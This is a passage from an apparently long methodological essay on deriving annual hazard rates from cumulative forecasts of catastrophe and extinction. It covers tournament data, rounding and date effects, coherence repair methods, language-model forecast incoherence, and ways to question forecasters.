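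In the nuclear rows, the rate of catastrophe falls by a third after 2050, but the rate of extinction almost triples. This odd pattern is easy to miss in the cumulative figures. Dividing the extinction rate by the catastrophe rate implies that about 0.2% of nuclear catastrophes before 2030 would kill everyone, rising to 0.7% in 2031–2050 and 2.9% in 2051–2100. The superforecasters may have expected much deadlier weapons, but it seems at least as likely that few of them compared the two sets of answers.

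The organisers also promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, but for later horizons they used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast. The rate for 2031–2050 therefore combines two answers given under different incentives. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones. They suggest that the prospect of embarrassing feedback restrained people less at longer horizons, which might account for part of the jump in the AI rates after 2030.

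The 16 superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction from AI than superforecasters as a whole. Their medians were 0.0001% by 2030, 0.002% by 2050 and 0.088% by 2100. These imply an annual rate after 2050 that is 18 times the rate for 2031–2050, compared with about five times for all superforecasters. Sixteen people is a small group, and skill at predicting others' opinions may not be much of a guide to accuracy about 2100.

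### Dates

"By 2030" can mean by the start or the end of the year. Clancy quotes the tournament's pandemic questions with the wording "by the end of 2030", which supports the later date. If forecasters instead took the nuclear question to mean the start of 2030, the first period lasts 7.17 years and the rate of nuclear catastrophe is 0.070% a year rather than 0.061%. The later rates stay the same if all the horizons move by one year. The rate for 2031–2050 is 0.067%, so this reading turns a slight rise in annual risk after 2030 into a slight fall.

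Clancy's calculation shows how easily this affects a conclusion. He wanted to know whether forecasters expected engineered pandemics to become more likely relative to natural ones, which would be a reason to worry about faster scientific progress. The XPT asked about pathogens that kill more than 1% of humans within five years. Superforecasters gave 0.25%, 1.5% and 4% for engineered pathogens, and 0.5%, 1.69% and 3.62% for others. Clancy counted seven years from 2023 to 2030, but the period from the start of 2023 to the end of 2030 is eight years.

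| Superforecasters' yearly rate | Clancy, to 2030 | Clancy, 2030–2050 | 8.17 years, to 2030 | 8.17 years, 2031–2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.031% | 0.063% |
| Other pathogens | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.061% | 0.060% |

Clancy reports that the engineered risk rises by 50% and the other risk falls by 15%. With the longer first period and no rounding before the comparison, the engineered risk doubles and the other risk falls by only 2%. His main conclusion holds, since the engineered risk still grows relative to the other. He still calls the evidence weak, because most of the changes are much smaller than the spread of opinion and only 14 biosecurity experts took part.

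The annual rate also depends on how the forecaster understood the five-year window. The detailed rules for the nuclear question counted deaths within any five-year period that began on or after 15 June 2022 and ended before the horizon. A sudden war in 2029 would count, because the five years could begin in 2024. But a forecaster who thought the five years had to follow the war would have considered only wars up to about the end of 2025. Her 0.5% would then cover a little over three years, which implies a rate of 0.16% a year.

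A misreading like this might explain why the rate for natural catastrophe doubles after 2030 while the rate for natural extinction, which had no five-year window, stays flat. If forecasters were thinking only of disasters before 2026, their first rate for natural catastrophe becomes 0.0008% a year, close to the later ones. This explanation is speculative, and nobody seems to have asked the forecasters about it.

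### Rounding

The smallest number in the table is the superforecasters' 0.0001% for extinction from AI by 2030. Clancy notes that the published medians keep the precision of the median forecaster's own answer, so a forecaster probably typed this figure and may have meant only "about one in a million". If the intended probability was anywhere from 0.00005% to 0.00015%, and we allow for both readings of "by 2030", the rate is between 0.000006% and 0.00002% a year. The rise after 2030 could then be about 70-fold to 240-fold, even if the 2050 figure is exact.

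The uncertainty in this first number has almost no effect on the later rates. If the true median for 2030 were ten times higher, the rate for 2031–2050 would fall only from 0.00150% to 0.00145%. Rounding matters most when an answer is tiny, or when the gap between two answers is small relative to the increments people round to.

Answers of exactly zero are a separate problem. At every stage, at least one superforecaster gave a 0% chance of extinction from AI by 2030. Taken literally, that means a hazard rate of zero and certainty that AI won't cause human extinction by then. These forecasters more likely gave up on finding a small enough number, so an analyst should treat the zero as "below some threshold" and report a range.

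### Medians that belong to different people

The median forecasts of risk by 2050 and by 2100 may come from different forecasters, so the annual rate they imply between those dates can be far from the rate that any of them believes, as in this invented group of three.

| Forecaster | By 2050 | By 2100 | Rate per year, 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 2% | 0.020% |
| Ben | 2% | 10% | 0.17% |
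| Carla | 6% | 7% | 0.021% |
| Median of each column | 2% | 7% | 0.021% |

The medians of 2% and 7% imply a rate of 0.10% a year, five times the median of the three individual rates. Nobody in the group believes the rate is 0.10%, since two think the later risk is much lower and one thinks it is higher.

Other percentiles have the same problem. For an engineered pandemic, Clancy represented pessimistic experts with values close to the 90th percentile at each horizon (5% by 2030, 10% by 2050 and 25% by 2100). After adjusting for other ways the world might change, he found a yearly risk of about 0.75% before 2030, 0.34% from 2030 to 2050 and 0.64% from 2050 to 2100. He considers this pattern inconsistent with a danger that begins later this century. But with 14 experts, the 90th percentile depends on one or two people, and they may not be the same people at each horizon, so the dip between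 2030 and 2050 may not reflect any one expert's opinion.

The remedy is to calculate the rates for each forecaster first and then summarise them. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for a related quantity in 2026, calculating each respondent's ratio of AI risk to total risk before taking the median. It has also released the raw XPT forecasts, so anyone can do the same for the tournament. The rates in the XPT table above were calculated from group medians, so odd patterns such as the growing deadliness of nuclear war could partly result from combining different people's forecasts.

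### When another cause could strike first

AI can't cause human extinction in 2080 if a pandemic already caused it in 2060. The cumulative probability of extinction from one cause therefore depends partly on how dangerous the other causes are. The formula above treats every world where AI hasn't caused extinction as still at risk from AI, including those where humanity has died out for another reason, so the rate it gives is slightly too low.

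If a cause makes up a constant share of the risk within each period, we can make the correction by multiplying the hazard rate for extinction from any cause by that cause's share of the interval probability. For superforecasters in 2051–2100, AI accounts for 0.35 of the 0.70 percentage points of extinction risk, or half. The hazard rate for extinction from any cause is 0.01409% a year, so the rate for AI is 0.00705%, compared with 0.00701% without the correction.

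The correction is a little larger for experts. The median expert in the tournament gave a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Given the AI experts' 3% for AI, the uncorrected rate is at most about 3% too low (0.97 / 0.94 ≈ 1.03). Both corrections are much smaller than the effects of dates and rounding. Catastrophes short of extinction need no correction if the question counts a nuclear catastrophe whether or not a pandemic came before it.

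Competing events matter much more when one of them is likely. Clancy wanted the rate of engineered pandemics in a world where humanity has not gone extinct and AI has not transformed society. He estimated from XPT answers that experts saw a 30.1% chance of the world leaving this state by 2100, made up of 5.1% for extinction from other causes and 25% for explosive economic growth, his stand-in for transformative AI. He then divided each pandemic forecast by the chance that the world would still be in this state at that horizon. This raised the experts' pandemic probability by 2100 from 10.25% to 14.62%, and their yearly rate after 2050 from 0.05% to 0.13%.

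That adjustment seems too large because it assumes that worlds that leave the present state by 2100 never have a pandemic, even though a world that leaves in 2090 could have one in 2040. To account for the years before worlds leave, we can divide the 2.25 percentage points that experts assign to 2051–2100 by fifty years and by the average share of worlds in which neither event has yet happened. If the chance of leaving is the same every year, as Clancy assumes, that share is about 71% and the rate is 0.063% a year. The competing event then raises the estimate by about a quarter, rather than more than doubling it.

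### A more recent set of forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026 covered catastrophes caused by AI at the same three horizons, under two scenarios for progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The rates below are for the period from 10 June 2026, when the survey closed, to the end of 2030, and use the median expert's answers.

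| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Rate per year to 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 0.018% | 0.046% | 0.020% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

The cumulative probabilities by 2050 and 2100 are roughly five times higher in the rapid scenario, as the institute's summary says, but the yearly rate before 2030 is more than twelve times higher. The ratio of yearly rates is about 4.5 between 2030 and 2050, and about 5.3 after 2050. In the rapid scenario, experts seem to expect the yearly risk to reach its full level almost immediately, stay there until mid-century and then halve.

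How level the annual risk stays depends on how respondents read the dates. If they took "by 2030" to mean the start of the year, the first rapid rate is 0.28% a year, and the annual risk falls by about a quarter after 2030. A one-year difference matters more here than in the XPT because the first period is much shorter.

The slow scenario is more sensitive to rounding. If the answers of 1% and 2% were rounded to the nearest whole percent, the unrounded values could both be 1.5%, or they could be 0.5% and 2.5%. The rate after 2050 could then be anything from zero to 0.04% a year, so the apparent fall from 0.046% may be mostly due to rounding. The same calculation for the rapid scenario gives 0.09% to 0.13% a year after 2050, which is still well below the earlier rate.

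These numbers don't show that opinion has changed since 2022, because the XPT's AI experts gave 0.35%, 5% and 12% without assuming any particular speed of progress, while each row here assumes a particular scenario. An overall forecast for 2026 would need the probability of each scenario, including those in between. The two panels also had different members.

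## Measuring contradictions in a set of forecasts and repairing them

Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2030, a 9% chance of one by the end of 2050, and a 10% chance that the first catastrophe comes between 2031 and 2050. Her two cumulative probabilities, 5% and 9%, imply an average hazard rate of 0.22% a year for 2031–2050. The 5% and the 10% together imply 0.56% a year. Before settling on a single rate, an analyst has to measure the contradiction and find which changes to the answers would remove it.

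### Checking the rules one at a time

The check starts with a list of the questions and of the outcomes that would settle them. Only three outcomes matter here.

| Question | Answer | If the first catastrophe comes by 2030 | If it comes in 2031–2050 | If none comes by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030? | 5% | Yes | No | No |
| First catastrophe in 2031–2050? | 10% | No | Yes | No |
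| Catastrophe by 2050? | 9% | Yes | Yes | No |

It follows from the table that the first two answers must sum to the third and that neither can exceed it. The rule that paraphrases must get the same probability matters if a survey asks about a catastrophe "by 31 December 2050" in one place and "before 1 January 2051" in another. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) also applies this rule to language models.

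Before counting violations, we need to allow for rounding. If the forecaster rounds to whole percentages, each answer can be off by half a percentage point, so a rule that links three answers can fail by up to 1.5 points without any real contradiction. Conditional questions need a similar allowance. If a forecaster rounds to 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, the coherent conditional answer for 2051–2100 can be anything from 4.2% to 6.3%.

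The rule that cumulative probabilities never fall needs no allowance for rounding if a forecaster rounds every number the same way, because consistent rounding can't reverse their order. Uneven rounding can, since a forecaster might round 4.6% by 2050 to 5% but enter 4.8% for 2100.

In the example, the 10% exceeds the 9% by one point, and the two periods sum to 15%, six points more than the answer for 2050. Rounding can't explain the six-point gap, because it would account for at most 5.5 points even if she rounded the 5% and the 10% to the nearest five points.

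It's useful to record whether the parts sum to too much or too little, but a forecaster's overall score shouldn't average these signed gaps. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues criticise early studies of coherence for doing this. In those studies, someone whose parts summed to six percentage points too much for one risk and six too little for another would have looked perfectly coherent.

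Repairing one rule at a time may also leave other rules broken. If we set both the 10% and the 9% to 9.5%, the interval no longer exceeds the whole, but the two periods now sum to 14.5%, more than the 9.5% for the whole. So we need a measure that covers all the answers at once.

### Distance to the nearest coherent set

One such measure comes from the *coherent approximation principle*, which Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed for combining the forecasts of a panel. It replaces the answers with the closest coherent set, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. Squaring penalizes one large change more than several small ones with the same total, so the method closes a gap of six points by moving all three answers by two. The repaired forecast is 3% by 2030, 8% for 2031–2050 and 11% by 2050. The incoherence score is its distance from the original forecast, √(2² + 2² +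 2²), or 3.46 points.

The size of the score is more informative than whether it is zero, since almost no one scores zero on a demanding test. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues asked undergraduates for the chances of simple and complex weather events. None of the students answered coherently, but coherent sets of probabilities existed close to their answers.

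The method has a statistical interpretation that helps in deciding when to trust it. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues point out in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* that the nearest coherent set is the best estimate of the forecaster's underlying coherent beliefs if each answer equals the true belief plus random noise of the same typical size. If some answers are noisier than others, they should move more. Suppose the typical error in the interval answer is twice that in each cumulative answer. Its variance is then four times as large, so it should account for four of the six points of adjustment, and the repaired forecast is 4%, 6% and 10%.

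For one risk, a spreadsheet can do the calculation, because there is just one more outcome than there are horizons. Ten risks with four possible timings each have about a million combinations, and no known method solves the general problem efficiently. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues instead divide the forecasts into small overlapping groups, such as two events and their conjunction, repair each group in turn, and repeat. They tested this on stock forecasts by 47 business students, which covered 1,598 events. The repair took about ten seconds, compared with several hours for an earlier method. The repaired forecasts are coherent within each group, but contradictions may remain between groups.

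### The profit a bettor can guarantee

Another measure is the size of the Dutch book that the answers allow. If a bettor sells the forecaster $100 tickets on the two shorter periods for $5 and $10, and buys a $100 ticket on the whole period from her for $9, the bettor gains $6 whatever happens. Doubling the size of every ticket would double this profit, so we divide it by the tickets' total face value. That gives $6 on $300, or 2 cents per dollar.

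With more questions, the most profitable combination of bets is hard to spot. Andrews and Sarkar find it by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity subject to linear limits. The program chooses stakes b to make the worst-case profit as large as possible:

maximise the minimum over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the forecast for question i, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if the answer to question i is "yes" under outcome j and 0 otherwise, as in the table above. A negative stake is a bet against the event. The stakes also help locate the contradiction, because the forecasts with non-zero stakes are enough to produce it.

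Andrews and Sarkar prove that the maximum profit is also the smallest adjustment that makes a set of answers coherent, measured by the answer that changes most. To become coherent, the forecaster in the example must change at least one of her three answers by two points or more. Rounding to whole percentages moves each answer by at most half a point, so if her underlying beliefs are coherent, the maximum profit can't exceed half a point, however many questions she answers.

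The guaranteed profit depends on the stake limit, so a published incoherence score is hard to interpret without that limit. If the bettor can stake a full unit on each ticket, the guaranteed profit is 6 points, which equals the smallest total change that would make the answers coherent. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) credits the general version of this result to De Bona and Finger (2015).

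With the limit that Andrews and Sarkar use, the betting measure reflects only the worst contradiction, while squared distance adds up across contradictions. If a forecaster makes the same mistake for ten unrelated risks, the betting measure stays at 2 points, but the distance grows from 3.46 to 10.95. The betting measure is better for finding serious errors, and squared distance is better for seeing how widespread errors are.

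### Repairing a falling sequence

Suppose another forecaster gives 4% by 2030, 3% by 2050 and 8% by 2100. Her first two answers imply a hazard rate of about −0.05% a year for 2031–2050, which is impossible. Averaging the two answers that are out of order and keeping the third gives 3.5%, 3.5% and 8%, the nearest coherent set by squared distance.

Sometimes the average falls below an earlier answer, and the averaging then has to include that answer too. If the answers are 5%, 6% and 1%, averaging the last two gives 3.5%, which is less than 5%, so all three become their average, 4%.

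This repair always gives neighbouring horizons equal cumulative probabilities, which implies a hazard rate of zero between them. The forecaster who said 4% and 3% almost certainly doesn't believe that there is no risk from 2031 to 2050. An analyst can use 3.5% as the estimate for either date, but should report the rate between them as unknown and probably low.

### What the repair guarantees

Predd and colleagues prove that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set scores better whatever happens. They also prove that the nearest coherent set does so, provided the measure of distance matches the scoring rule, as squared distance matches the Brier score. The table gives the total Brier penalty on the three questions before and after the repair.

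| What happens | 5%, 10%, 9% | 3%, 8%, 11% |
|---|---|---|
| First catastrophe by 2030 | 1.7406 | 1.7394 |
| First catastrophe in 2031–2050 | 1.6406 | 1.6394 |
| No catastrophe by 2050 | 0.0206 | 0.0194 |

The penalty falls by 0.0012 every time, which is the square of the distance between the two sets (0.0346²). In other cases the penalty may fall by more than the squared distance, but never by less.

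Replacing an incoherent set of forecasts with the nearest coherent set lowers the Brier penalty whichever outcome occurs. Each possible outcome corresponds to a perfect set of forecasts made up of zeros and ones, and the coherent sets are all the weighted averages of these perfect sets. Together they form a convex shape whose corners are the outcomes. The Brier penalty is the squared distance from the forecasts to the corner for the outcome that occurs, and moving from a point outside a convex shape to the nearest point on it reduces the distance to every corner.

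The theorem requires a finite list of questions and a continuous proper scoring rule, and it applies to the total penalty across all the questions. Predd and colleagues leave open whether it also holds for discontinuous rules. The scoring rule may differ between questions, so the theorem also covers a repair that moves noisier answers further, as long as the score weights the questions the same way the repair does.

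Conditional answers are harder to repair because they enter the rules through multiplication, and the guarantee covers only rules that add and subtract. The simplest solution is to repair the cumulative and interval answers, then calculate the conditional answers from the repaired ones.

The guarantee applies to the total penalty, so the penalty on a single answer can still rise. If no catastrophe comes by 2050, the penalty on the 2050 question rises from 0.0081 to 0.0121. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with elections. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest coherent forecasts are 45% for both. If the true chances were 40% and 30%, the repair would improve the second forecast but make the first, which was correct, too high.

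Yuan and colleagues argue that the evidence behind each answer should determine which one is changed, and they trained a language model to reconcile forecasts using the reasoning given for them. When the forecasters are people, mathematical repair is mainly useful for contradictions that remain after they have reviewed their own answers. The guaranteed gain in accuracy is usually small, and tests of whether repair improves accuracy in practice have had mixed results.

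### Where squared distance fails

Squared distance treats a change of two percentage points the same for any risk, although the change is much larger relative to a 0.1% risk than to a 10% risk. Suppose the forecaster answered 0.1%, 10% and 5% to the same three questions. The gap is now 5.1 points, and dividing it equally would put the risk by 2030 at −1.6%. Since probabilities can't be negative, the calculation sets that answer to zero and the other two to 7.5%.

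| | By 2030 | First in 2031–2050 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.1% | 10% | 5% |
| Nearest by squared distance | 0% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Nearest by relative entropy | 0.070% | 7.04% | 7.11% |

Nothing in her answers suggests that a catastrophe before 2031 is impossible. The theorem still holds because the Brier score penalizes answers of 0.1% and zero almost equally. If the catastrophe happens by 2030, the penalties on that question are 0.998 and 1, respectively. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for an event that happens is minus the logarithm of its probability, so an answer of zero would receive an infinite penalty.

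Repairing forecasts by minimizing squared distance can also inflate a small risk. A forecaster might give 0.1% for a first catastrophe by 2030, 2% for 2031–2050, 5% for 2051–2100 and 90% for "later or never". These sum to 97.1%, so the repair adds a quarter of the missing 2.9 percentage points to each. The risk by 2030 becomes 0.825%, more than eight times her original forecast.

*Relative entropy* avoids both problems by measuring changes as ratios. If p is an original answer and q its replacement, the distance is the sum of q ln(q/p) − q + p over all the questions. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, shows that when exactly one of the listed events must happen, minimizing squared distance adds the same amount to every answer, while minimizing relative entropy multiplies every answer by the same factor. In the example with four periods, that factor is about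 1.03, so 0.1% becomes 0.103%. In the example with three questions, minimizing relative entropy multiplies the answers for the two periods by 0.70 and divides the answer for 2050 by 0.70. In the repaired forecast, a first catastrophe in 2031–2050 is still a hundred times as likely as one by 2030.

Relative entropy isn't symmetric, so the order of the two sets in the formula matters. Pettigrew notes that the guarantee of lower penalties applies only if we measure from the coherent set to the original answers, as in the formula above. Measuring in the other direction gives 0.075%, 7.48% and 7.55%. The penalties in this guarantee come from a different score than Brier's. The distance that matches the logarithmic score includes the chance that each event doesn't happen, and gives 0.068%, 7.07% and 7.14%. These differences are small compared with the difference between 0.07% and zero.

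When the probabilities are larger, the choice of distance has less effect on the repaired forecasts but can still affect the hazard rates. For the original 5%, 10% and 9%, relative entropy gives 3.9%, 7.7% and 11.6%, while squared distance gives 3%, 8% and 11%. The hazard rate for 2031–2050 is almost the same, at 0.42% a year with relative entropy and 0.43% with squared distance. The rate from the start of 2027 through 2030 differs more, at 0.99% a year with relative entropy and 0.76% with squared distance.

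Relative entropy's weakness is that it can't change an answer of zero, because it adjusts answers by multiplying them. If a forecaster says 0% by 2030, 3% for 2031–2050 and 5% by 2050, she probably rounded a small risk down to zero. Squared distance raises the first answer to 0.67%, but relative entropy leaves it at zero and sets the other two to 3.9%. Relative entropy still seems the better default for catastrophe forecasts, provided the analyst first replaces each zero with a small positive number and checks how much the result depends on the number chosen.

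### Incoherence in language models

In September 2026, Andrews and Sarkar published the largest application of the betting measure so far, with 365,100 answers from fifteen language models. They gave the models sixty days of a stock's returns and asked for the probability that a future day's return would fall in a given range. For the next day's return, they formed fourteen questions from four ranges and their combinations. In the main test, the models answered each question in a separate session, without seeing their other answers.

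The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2 points per unit staked for the most coherent of the fifteen models, GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 points, about a hundred times as much, for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. Andrews and Sarkar could statistically distinguish 101 of the 105 pairs of models by their incoherence, but only 32 by their accuracy.

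The theorem helps explain why incoherence can vary so much more than accuracy. A score of 20 points means that at least one answer has to change by 0.2, so repair must lower the total Brier penalty by at least 0.2², or 0.04. That minimum is only about 0.003 per question across fourteen questions, so a set of forecasts can contain severe contradictions and lose little average accuracy.

Questions that linked several days made the answers more incoherent. Since adding questions can never lower the betting measure, Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely their questions were related. In the closely linked sets, two of the answers had to sum to a third. For example, the chance of a sharp fall on the first day must equal the chance of a sharp fall on both days plus the chance of one on the first day only. Incoherence was 0.21 points higher in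 these sets than in sets where the questions about two days were spread over different events. The same kind of sum rule links an interval probability to two cumulative ones, so forecasts for several horizons may well contain similar errors.

These further experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B. Random variation explains little of its incoherence, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. Asking all fourteen questions in one prompt reduced the incoherence almost to the level that rounding would produce. Irrelevant remarks increased it, most of all when the user mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% or said they felt optimistic.

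Andrews and Sarkar also asked about returns two, five and ten years ahead. Incoherence was 0.80, 0.70 and 0.77 points, roughly four times the figure for the next day, but it didn't grow between two and ten years. These questions were about the return on a single day, so they don't test how models handle a risk that accumulates over the whole period.

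## Telling a contradiction from a real change in the risk

Forecasts can satisfy every rule of probability and still imply a yearly risk that rises or falls sharply from one period to the next. Correcting forecasts mathematically for incoherence doesn't change these ones, because they contain no contradiction. The forecaster may have a good reason for the change, or she may never have thought about the periods between the horizons and would reject the implied rates if she saw them.

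### When the danger itself changes

The rate should rise if the source of the danger doesn't exist yet. Someone who expects a new technique for making pandemic viruses to arrive around 2040 has no reason to assign it much risk before 2030. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy interprets the 2022 tournament this way and treats the rise in the implied pandemic risk as the extra danger of a "time of perils", a period of higher risk that may end. If the rise came from careless answers about the periods, his estimate of the extra danger would be wrong.

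A rate can also fall because a dangerous period ends. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, an essay that applies survival analysis to humanity, separates continuing risks, such as asteroid impacts, from transition risks, which lower the chance of survival by a fixed proportion at a single moment. If nobody knows when the transition will come, the same total drop is spread over many years.

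Suppose a forecaster expects one such transition, with a 4% chance of catastrophe, and thinks it equally likely to come in any year from 2031 to 2070. To be coherent, her forecasts should be 0% by 2030, 2% by 2050, and 4% by both 2070 and 2100. The implied rate is zero through 2030, 0.10% a year from 2031 to 2070, and zero again after that. If a survey asks only about 2030, 2050 and 2100, the implied rate after 2050 will be 0.04% a year, which averages twenty years at 0.10% with thirty at zero.

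Protection may grow as well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models safety research as building a stock of knowledge that reduces the danger from every later AI system. In its numerical scenario, a lab that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the danger at a given level of capability about every three months. But according to the paper, nobody has measured how much protection such research provides, so a forecaster who explains a falling risk this way can't support the speed of the decline with data.

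How fast the hazard rate falls matters a great deal over a century. A rate that stays at 0.5% a year gives a 39% chance of catastrophe within a hundred years. If the rate starts at 0.5% and halves every decade, the chance is 3.5% after ten years and 7.0% after a hundred, and it barely rises after that. A forecaster who expects the rate to fall this way should give almost the same probability of catastrophe by 2100 as by 2200.

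Assuming a constant rate also has consequences that a forecaster might reject. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a post about whether humanity is in a brief period of high risk, points out that even a risk of 0.01% per century leaves almost no chance of surviving for ten billion years, if the risk is independent from one century to the next. The commenter finds this absurd. Whether or not it is, an analyst who demands a constant rate is asking the forecaster to accept it.

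### Uncertainty about the rate

The implied rate can fall even when the forecaster believes that the danger never changes, because she may not know how large it is. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the hazard rate is 5% a year or 0.05% a year, and that whichever it is, it will stay the same. Her probability of getting through t years without a catastrophe is the average of two survival probabilities:

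S(t) = ½ exp(−0.05t) + ½ exp(−0.0005t).

Over ten years, the chance of survival is 60.7% at the high rate and 99.5% at the low one. The average is 80.1%, so the coherent ten-year forecast is a risk of 19.9%. Over a hundred years, the chances of survival are 0.7% and 95.1%. The average is 47.9%, so the coherent forecast is a risk of 52.1%. Together, these forecasts imply an annual risk of 2.2% for the first decade and 0.57% for the following ninety years. An analyst who extended the first rate to the whole century would forecast a risk of 89%.

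| Years without a catastrophe | Probability that the true rate is 5% | Hazard rate at that point | Cumulative probability, seen from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5% a year | 0% |
| 10 | 38% | 1.9% a year | 19.9% |
| 50 | 7.8% | 0.43% a year | 47.1% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 0.085% a year | 52.1% |

The forecaster's hazard rate falls because each year without a catastrophe is evidence against the high rate. After fifty such years, she should be over 90% confident that she lives in the safer kind of world.

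Demographers know this effect from mixed populations. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, explain that the rate at which released prisoners reoffend could fall over time even if no individual's risk changes. In one of their examples, 80% of a group has a hazard rate of 0.06 and the rest has a rate of 0.01. The average rate falls from 0.05 to about 0.014 after 75 units of time, because most of the high-risk members have already left the group. The same arithmetic applies to a catastrophe forecaster, who observes only one world, if we replace the members of the group with the worlds she thinks possible. It also applies when an analyst averages the survival probabilities of several people who disagree about the rate.

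*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) separates a change in the evidence about a risk from a change in the risk itself, which matters when questioning a forecaster. The longer a radioactive atom of unknown type survives, the more likely it is to have been a stable type all along, though the atom itself hasn't changed. Ord shows that if every constant hazard rate from zero up to some maximum is equally likely at the start, the observer's estimate of the rate eventually approaches 1/t, where t is the time survived. After a hundred years without the event, the estimate is about 1% a year, provided the maximum was well above that.

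The implied rate can fall even while the true rate is growing. Ord finds that this happens in the long run if the true rate grows in proportion to any fixed power of time, such as time squared, and the forecaster is unsure enough of the rate's size. It doesn't happen if the true rate grows exponentially. So a forecaster whose implied rate falls after 2050 doesn't necessarily expect a safer world, and a government that relaxed because of her forecast could be making a mistake.

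### Why a forecast of nuclear war isn't a coin flip

The same reasoning applies to the calculation that turns a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war into 63% over a century. That calculation assumes we know the yearly risk is 1%. But we are unsure of the risk, and each year without nuclear war is slight evidence that it is lower than we thought.

How much this lowers the forecast for the century depends on how uncertain the forecaster is. If she thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% a year, the average is still 1% but the probability over a century is 47%. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the rate is 10% a year and a 90% chance that it is zero, she should give about 1% for the first year and only 10% for the century. Those answers are coherent even though she doesn't expect the later years to be safer.

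Uncertainty about the rate doesn't make every low forecast for the century reasonable. At a rate of 10% a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for eighty years is about 0.03%, so the period since 1945 is strong evidence against that rate, unless the forecaster thinks the danger became much greater recently. As Ord notes, an observer learns very little from further survival when plenty of data have already established the rate, as with human life expectancy. Uncertainty about the rate is a better explanation for a low forecast when the risk has little or no track record.

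If the true rate is constant but unknown, the implied rate can stay level or fall as the horizon lengthens, but it can't rise. A forecaster who gives 19.9% for ten years can therefore give at most 89% for a hundred. To give a higher figure, she must expect the world to become more dangerous. Nearly any single drop in the implied rate fits some set of possible constant rates, so this explanation is worth accepting only if the forecaster can say roughly which rates she has in mind and how likely she thinks each one is.

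### How to question a forecaster

Suppose a survey opens on 1 January 2027, and a forecaster puts the probability of a catastrophe at 5% by the end of 2030, 6% by the end of 2050 and 7% by the end of 2100. She describes the danger as steady. An interviewer can take her through four steps.

1. **Show her the implied rates.** They are 1.3% a year until the end of 2030, 0.05% a year from 2031 to 2050 and 0.02% a year after that. It helps to add what a steady risk would mean: at the first rate, her answers would be 26% by 2050 and 61% by 2100.
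2. **Ask for her reason.** The interviewer should do this before mentioning any possible reasons, since it's easy to agree with a plausible explanation after hearing it. The interviewer should also say that a changing rate is not necessarily a mistake.
3. **Ask for the conditional forecast.** If no catastrophe has happened by the end of 2030, what is the chance of one by the end of 2050? Her cumulative answers imply 1.1%. If she says 5%, she believes in more risk after 2030 than her original answers allowed.
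4. **Let her revise any of her answers.** The mistake may be in the first horizon and not the later ones.

If she really thinks the risk is steady and trusts her 7% for 2100, her other answers should be about 0.4% by 2030 and 2.3% by 2050. If she thinks it is steady but trusts her 5% for 2030, she should give 61% by 2100. Both revisions produce a constant rate, but the second makes the risk by 2100 almost nine times as high. The last step, choosing between them, can't be left to a formula, because only she can say which of her original answers she had thought about.

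Some forecasters who are shown their rates will smooth the numbers because they assume that the interviewer wants a constant rate. Interviewers can guard against this by showing the rates to every forecaster, including those whose answers look sensible, so that forecasters don't take the question as a sign that they made an error. The follow-up question can then depend on the pattern in the rates.

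| Implied rates | A possible reason | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Almost zero, then much higher | The technology doesn't exist yet | When do you expect it, and how dangerous will each year be after it arrives? |
| High for one period, then much lower | A dangerous transition ends | What ends the danger, and how likely is it that this never happens? |
| Falling gradually | Protection grows, or the forecaster doesn't know the rate | If you learned today's true rate, would you still expect it to fall? |
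| Zero between two horizons | Rounding | Do you think a catastrophe in that period is impossible? |

The question about learning the true rate distinguishes between two beliefs that produce the same cumulative forecasts. A forecaster who expects better protection to lower the risk will answer yes, while one who is only unsure how high the risk already is will answer no.

The strongest sign of an error is a rate that collapses right after the first horizon although the forecaster says the risk is steady, as in the example. A new technology can't explain the drop, since it would make the rate rise, and by calling the risk steady she has ruled out a transition or growing protection. The remaining explanation is that she is uncertain about the rate. But for that to produce a 24-fold drop after only four years, she would have to believe there is about a one-in-twenty chance that the rate is roughly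 50% a year or more. Few people believe that about a danger that has existed for decades. It seems much more likely that she picked a number that felt right for "a small risk" and adjusted it slightly for each later date.

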